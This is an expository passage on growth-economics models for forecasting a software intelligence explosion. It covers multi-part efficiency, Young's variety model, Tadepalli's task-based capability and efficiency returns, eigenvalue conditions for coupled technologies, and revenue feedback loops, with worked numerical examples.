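A single A predicts well when the parts improve at the same rate. For instance, if A1 is always twice A2, the formula gives A = 2/3 × A2. Overall efficiency is then proportional to each part's efficiency, so the growth equation for A2 also holds for A with a different constant.

Human researchers have a reason to keep the parts at similar levels. In the lopsided company, a 10% improvement in the first step raises overall efficiency by 9%, whereas a 10% improvement in the second raises it by only 0.8%. Unless the first step is much harder to improve, managers should move people to it. If companies have usually done this, the parts have stayed at similar levels, and a single A may have described past progress well.

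This also explains why a good fit to past data is limited evidence about automation. The historical values of λ and β reflect research by people who could choose which part to work on. If AI systems can improve only some parts, progress across the parts becomes unbalanced just when the forecast begins. Human researchers could still move to the neglected parts, but their number stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion, while the number of automated researchers rises with A. The single number becomes a good guide again if AI systems can do every kind of AI research about equally well, which is close to what Chan and colleagues and Forethought assume.

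Having many parts also helps, because luck averages out across them. Jones's model has so many products that a lucky draw in one doesn't affect the total. A company would resemble the model if it had thousands of small, separate sources of improvement, but not if its progress depended on two or three large components, because a breakthrough or dead end in one of them could change the growth rate for years.

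To check for a bottleneck in the two-part model, outsiders would need to know only the share of a company's compute that goes to steps AI can improve, not every method the company uses. If that share is s, AI can raise overall efficiency by a factor of at most 1/(1−s), which is 2 for the balanced company and 1.1 for the lopsided one. Companies can measure s for their current process, but they would have to judge which steps AI can improve, and those steps may change with each new model.

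## What changes when technology has more than one dimension

A company with ten times as many researchers can improve its existing products faster or develop more new ones. The growth equation for ideas combines both in a single technology level, A. In the late 1990s, several economists modeled the two separately to explain why rich countries had hired more and more researchers without growing any faster.

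### More products instead of better ones

*Growth without Scale Effects* (Young 1998) took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, who observed in 1935 that inventors often find quite different solutions to the same problem at about the same time. For example, James Watt needed a guide for the piston rod of his steam engine, and Gilfillan found a 1901 book that listed 20 ways to make one. A large market may support 20 such devices and a small one only 10, but improving all 20 at the same pace takes twice as many researchers as improving 10.

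Technology in Young's model has two dimensions, the number of product lines and the quality of each. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers and 100 product lines, and the ten researchers on each line improve its quality by 2% a year. If the number of researchers doubles but the number of lines stays the same, each line has 20 researchers and, under Romer's equation, its quality grows by 4% a year. If the number of lines doubles too, each line still has ten researchers and its quality still grows by 2% a year.

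In the model, a larger market is more profitable, so new firms enter with their own product lines until each product earns only what it did before. How much a firm improves its product depends on how strongly customers respond to quality and how steeply research costs rise with quality, neither of which depends on market size. The greater choice gives consumers a one-time gain. With one plausible value for how easily products substitute for each other, doubling the number of lines raises output per person by 19%, after which growth returns to 2%.

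In *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing*, Howitt (1999) showed that the growth rate can stay constant while population and research effort keep rising. New products split the growing demand, so the reward for any one innovation does not increase with population. Pietro Peretto published a similar model in 1998.

A forecaster who represented this economy with one number would misread it. Suppose research effort and the number of lines both grow by 5% a year while quality grows by 2%. If we ignore the gain from variety, dividing quality growth by growth in research effort gives returns to research, r, of 0.4. The forecaster would conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. With λ = 1, they would expect growth to halve within 20 years if research effort stopped rising, but in Young's model growth would stay at 2%.

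A software intelligence explosion needs faster progress in only one line, AI systems that do AI research. A company with millions of automated researchers could put most of them on that line instead of starting more products. If past researchers spread out over more and more projects, an r estimated from the whole field would be too low for such a company. It is unclear how large this error might be, since research productivity has also fallen within narrow fields such as corn breeding.

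### How exact the balance has to be

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, replied that the result depends on a special case. If the number of product lines is proportional to E^v, where E is research effort, then the number of researchers per line is proportional to E^(1−v), and so is the growth rate of quality. (Jones uses population, which is proportional to E because a constant share of people do research.) In the table, growth starts at 2% and research effort rises thirtyfold, roughly as it did in the United States between 1948 and 2014.

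| v | Researchers per line, compared with the start | Growth rate of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 1.1 | 0.71 | 1.4% |
| 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.7% |

Growth is independent of scale only if v is exactly 1. When v is lower, growth keeps rising with population. When v is higher, quality growth fades to zero, leaving only the gain from variety, which depends on population growth, as in Jones's equation. Young's model also requires β to be exactly 0 within each line, while Jones's equation requires only that β be positive. Jones acknowledged that nobody could say which type of model described growth best without estimates of these parameters.

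Young calls the absence of any scale effect a "knife-edge case", but denies that it is extreme, because a larger market could also reduce growth if customers with more products to choose from responded less to quality. He also shows that the scale effect returns if existing product lines make it cheaper to open new ones, because the number of lines then grows faster in a larger economy.

According to Gray and Grimaud, most models of this type assume the special case, in which the number of lines rises in proportion to population. They add that some economists have derived this from the behaviour of competing firms and that there is empirical evidence for it. But they point out that knowledge must also not spread too widely between lines. If researchers could use ideas from every line, doubling the number of lines would give each researcher twice as many ideas to draw on, and growth would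 speed up again. This does not happen if each innovation reaches only a fixed number of lines. General-purpose technologies such as electricity reach nearly all lines, but Gray and Grimaud argue that they are rare enough for the resulting scale effect to be small.

In AI, methods spread easily from one application to another. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and developers now use it for images, speech and proteins. So automated researchers might speed up each other's work even if a company divided them among many projects. Young's model shows that more research does not necessarily mean faster progress, but it is a weak reason to expect the same of AI research.

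### Research as a set of tasks

Tadepalli divides the abilities of AI systems instead of the products. Jones's equation treats research effort as a single sum of the units each researcher contributes. If Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, counts for as much as 500 first-year computer science students, then 501 students together do better research than he does. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could substitute for any stronger system or any person.

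To avoid this, Tadepalli adapts a model of automation by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, research consists of many tasks, and people can do all of them. Capability is the share of tasks that AI systems can also do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the compute available for running AI systems gives the amount of AI labour, in researcher-equivalents.

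The tasks are complements, so a lot of work on one cannot fully make up for neglecting another. The elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour, and h the share of tasks that only humans can do. If σ is 1/2, research effort is

E = 1 / [(1−h)²/X + h²/L]

This holds while AI labour is more plentiful on the automated tasks than human labour is on the rest. Otherwise, people help with the automated tasks, and research effort is just L + X. With 1,000 human researchers, the formula gives:

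| AI labour | Effort if humans must do half the tasks | Effort if humans must do a tenth | Effort if humans must do a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 million | 4,000 | 93,000 | 930,000 |
| Unlimited | 4,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |

Research effort becomes very large only when both capability and efficiency are high. When humans must do half the tasks, increasing AI labour a hundredfold raises research effort by only 10%, because the human tasks limit the total. With AI labour of 10,000, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to research effort, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

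### Two returns instead of one

Both capability and efficiency improve as A rises. Efficiency is proportional to A^m, and the human-only share of tasks is proportional to A^(−μ). With fixed compute, AI labour rises as A^m. The limit that human tasks place on research effort (the last row of the table) rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of these two rates. Substituting it into the growth equation shows that progress keeps accelerating only if both of the following are true:

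efficiency returns = mλ/β > 1

capability returns = μλ/((1−σ)β) > 1

AI never does every research task in this model, but an explosion is still possible because the share left to humans can shrink fast enough for the limit to keep rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones had emphasised complete automation as the condition for explosive growth.

For efficiency returns, the estimate is Tadepalli's r of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The central estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At these central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold. Both conditions then hold, the efficiency condition only narrowly.

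To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability returns in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from past AI development, so Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A more robust result is that efficiency is probably the tighter constraint, since its returns were lower than the capability returns in 80% of the draws.

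### How to measure capability

The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it publishes only aggregate shares.

Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon. The calculation assumes that a task's difficulty is the time a skilled person needs for it, and that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. It also requires the distribution of research time across tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli estimates this by fitting a Pareto distribution to METR's 96 tasks, which gives an index of 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then leaves humans with 2^(−1.31), or 40%, of their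 remaining work, and AI takes over the rest.

Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this to software and the rest to growing compute. With σ = 0.61, the value used in *GATE*, and staff growth of 0.86, the capability returns are

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs.

This estimate is less secure than its distance from 1 suggests. If tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0), the capability returns fall to about 1.35. With the lowest Pareto index that Tadepalli considers, 0.52, they fall to about 1.4, and with both changes they fall to about 0.5. The median in the random draws is 2.01, well below the central estimate. The Pareto index describes a set of tasks that METR assembled for testing AI systems, and real research may contain a larger share of very long projects.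 In that case, each doubling of the time horizon would automate less than 60% of the remaining work.

### What the two returns leave out

The model separates capability from efficiency, but both depend on the same A. With the central values, each doubling of efficiency comes with a 58% fall in the human-only share. In the model, therefore, one company cannot have an efficient system with few abilities while another has an inefficient one with many, unless they differ in compute or something else outside A. Managers also cannot move researchers from extending AI's abilities to improving its efficiency when efficiency is the bottleneck. If real companies can do this, the model may understate how far progress could accelerate.

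Tadepalli suggests that, in the model, a government could rule out an explosion by limiting only efficiency progress, and that the efficiency returns would have to fall by 6% at the central estimate and by 60% at the upper end of the interval. Such a limit would have to separate methods that make AI cheaper to run from methods that extend what it can do, and many methods do both.

The model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. If AI does an automated task better at the same cost, the model represents this as greater efficiency, as though more copies were doing the task. This assumption is more reasonable for fixing a bug than for choosing a research direction. Tadepalli acknowledges the problem but considers the assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. The model also leaves out an explosion driven by AI that chooses research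 directions better than any person, a possibility the AI Futures Project treats as important.

The two conditions concern the very long run, so growth can accelerate a great deal even if the model fails the test for an explosion. In the table, λ and β are 1, σ is 1/2, and the capability returns are 3.45, but the efficiency returns are only 0.9. There are 1,000 human researchers, and half of the tasks initially require them.

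| A compared with the start | Human-only share of tasks | Growth rate of A if AI labour starts at 10,000 | Growth rate of A if AI labour starts at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4.6% | 2.4 | 27 |
| 8 | 1.4% | 2.3 | 92 |
| 32 | 0.13% | 2.0 | 171 |
| 1,024 | almost zero | 1.4 | 125 |

With AI labour of 1 million, most of it has little effect at first because the human tasks hold research back. As AI learns to do those tasks, more of this labour becomes useful, and growth rises to more than a hundred times its initial rate before slowly declining. With AI labour of 10,000, growth stays below three times its initial rate. Neither case counts as an explosion. Forecasting the first few years of automation therefore requires knowing the initial amount of AI labour as well as the two returns.

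### Technologies that feed one another

Adding a dimension can also strengthen the feedback loop. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek let several technologies improve separately, with progress in each affecting the others. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to AI. They put the elasticities into a matrix, a table in which each row describes how fast one technology improves.

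For example, suppose there are two technologies, software and chip design. The entries are invented and give the percentage by which yearly improvement in each technology rises when one of the two technologies rises by one percent.

| | Software rises by 1% | Chip design rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in software | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly improvement in chip design | 0.3% | 0.7% |

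Neither software nor chip design can sustain accelerating growth on its own. If software rises by 10% while chip design stays the same, the yearly improvement in software rises by only about 6%, so its growth rate falls. Similarly, if chip design rises by 10% while software stays the same, the yearly improvement in chip design rises by only about 7%.

Now let both grow, software by 10% and chip design by 8.8%. The yearly improvement in software rises by

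0.6 × 10% + 0.5 × 8.8% = 10.4%

and the yearly improvement in chip design by

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 8.8% = 9.2%

Both improvements rise about 1.04 times as fast as the technologies, so both growth rates go up. The factor 1.04 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the number by which the matrix multiplies a set of growth rates when it leaves their proportions unchanged. In Davidson et al.'s work, acceleration sustains itself if the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

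If two technologies both fall short of 1 alone, one can check whether they accelerate together without calculating eigenvalues. They do if the product of their effects on each other is larger than the product of their shortfalls. Software falls short by 0.4 and chip design by 0.3, which multiply to 0.12. Their effects on each other are 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.15, so the pair accelerates. Both effects are necessary. If better software did nothing for chip design, the product of the effects would be 0, and the pair could not sustain acceleration, however much better chips helped software.

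An eigenvalue of 1.04 is barely above the threshold. Each doubling of software would raise its growth rate by less than 3%, so software would have to improve by a factor of about 5 × 10^24 before progress became ten times as fast. That exceeds even Forethought's highest limit for software, so in practice this acceleration would look almost like steady growth.

In this example there is no software intelligence explosion, because that scenario holds hardware fixed and the figure for software alone is only 0.6. A forecaster who estimated a single A from years when both technologies grew could wrongly attribute the 1.04 to software alone.

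### Acceleration through money

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a revenue loop. More capable AI systems earn more, and companies can spend the revenue on chips and data. Technology is then one of several stocks, along with training compute, data, and the compute used to run experiments and AI researchers. If output finances these stocks one for one, acceleration sustains itself when the contributions of three loops sum to more than 1.

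As an invented example, suppose that β is 1, that a 1% rise in A raises AI capability by 1%, and that this speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.8%. The research loop then contributes 0.8, which is too little by itself. Suppose also that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.2%, that 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 1%, and that 1% more research compute speeds up discovery by 0.5%.

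| Loop | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms, more capable AI, better algorithms | 0.8 × 1 / 1 | 0.8 |
| More revenue, more training compute and data | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| More revenue, more research compute | 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.1 |

Progress accelerates when the revenue loops are included. In the second loop, revenue pays for more compute and data, which raises capability without involving A. If this loop were strong enough, AI could accelerate without any improvement in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies are obviously already reinvesting revenue in this way, and that doing so does not require AI to have a visible effect on the whole economy.

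These loops are slower than the research loop, because a company has to earn the money and then wait for chips and data centres. The calculation also requires several elasticities that nobody has measured well, including the effect of capability on revenue.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The revenue loop depends on which AI capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones matter for the research loop. AI could therefore get better at AI research at an accelerating pace without getting much better at, say, running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

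For algorithms to accelerate, the effects of A on further discovery, both direct and through narrow capabilities, must add up to more than 1. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the total must also exceed 1 after adding what Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. This is the percentage change in A's effect on broad capabilities when A rises by 1%, where the effect is the percentage improvement that a 1% rise in A produces. Suppose the first sum is 1.2, but the effect on broad capabilities shrinks by 0.3% with each 1% rise in A. The total is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so algorithms accelerate while growth in broad capabilities slows down.

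| A compared with the start | Growth rate of A | Effect of A on broad capabilities | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

After algorithms improve 1,024-fold, algorithmic progress is four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities improve at only half their initial rate. Cunningham and colleagues give a plausible reason for such a difference in speed. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while practical work in other areas may need data that are hard to collect.

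They also call their division a strong simplification. AI may learn fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, including algorithm design and much of mathematics and programming. Progress on those tasks would affect the economy directly, and some of it could spread to tasks that are harder to check. The split is therefore a stronger reason not to infer economic effects directly from A than to expect those effects to be small.

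If broad capabilities stopped improving, revenue might stop rising too. In the revenue example, the two loops that depend on money would add nothing, and the total would fall from 1.1 back to 0.8, below the threshold. So additional dimensions make an explosion harder when the parts limit one another, as tasks do in Tadepalli's model, and easier when progress in one speeds up progress in another, as with software and chip design in the matrix. To tell which applies, forecasters need to know how fast one part improves while another stays fixed, but software, compute and revenue have all been growing together.
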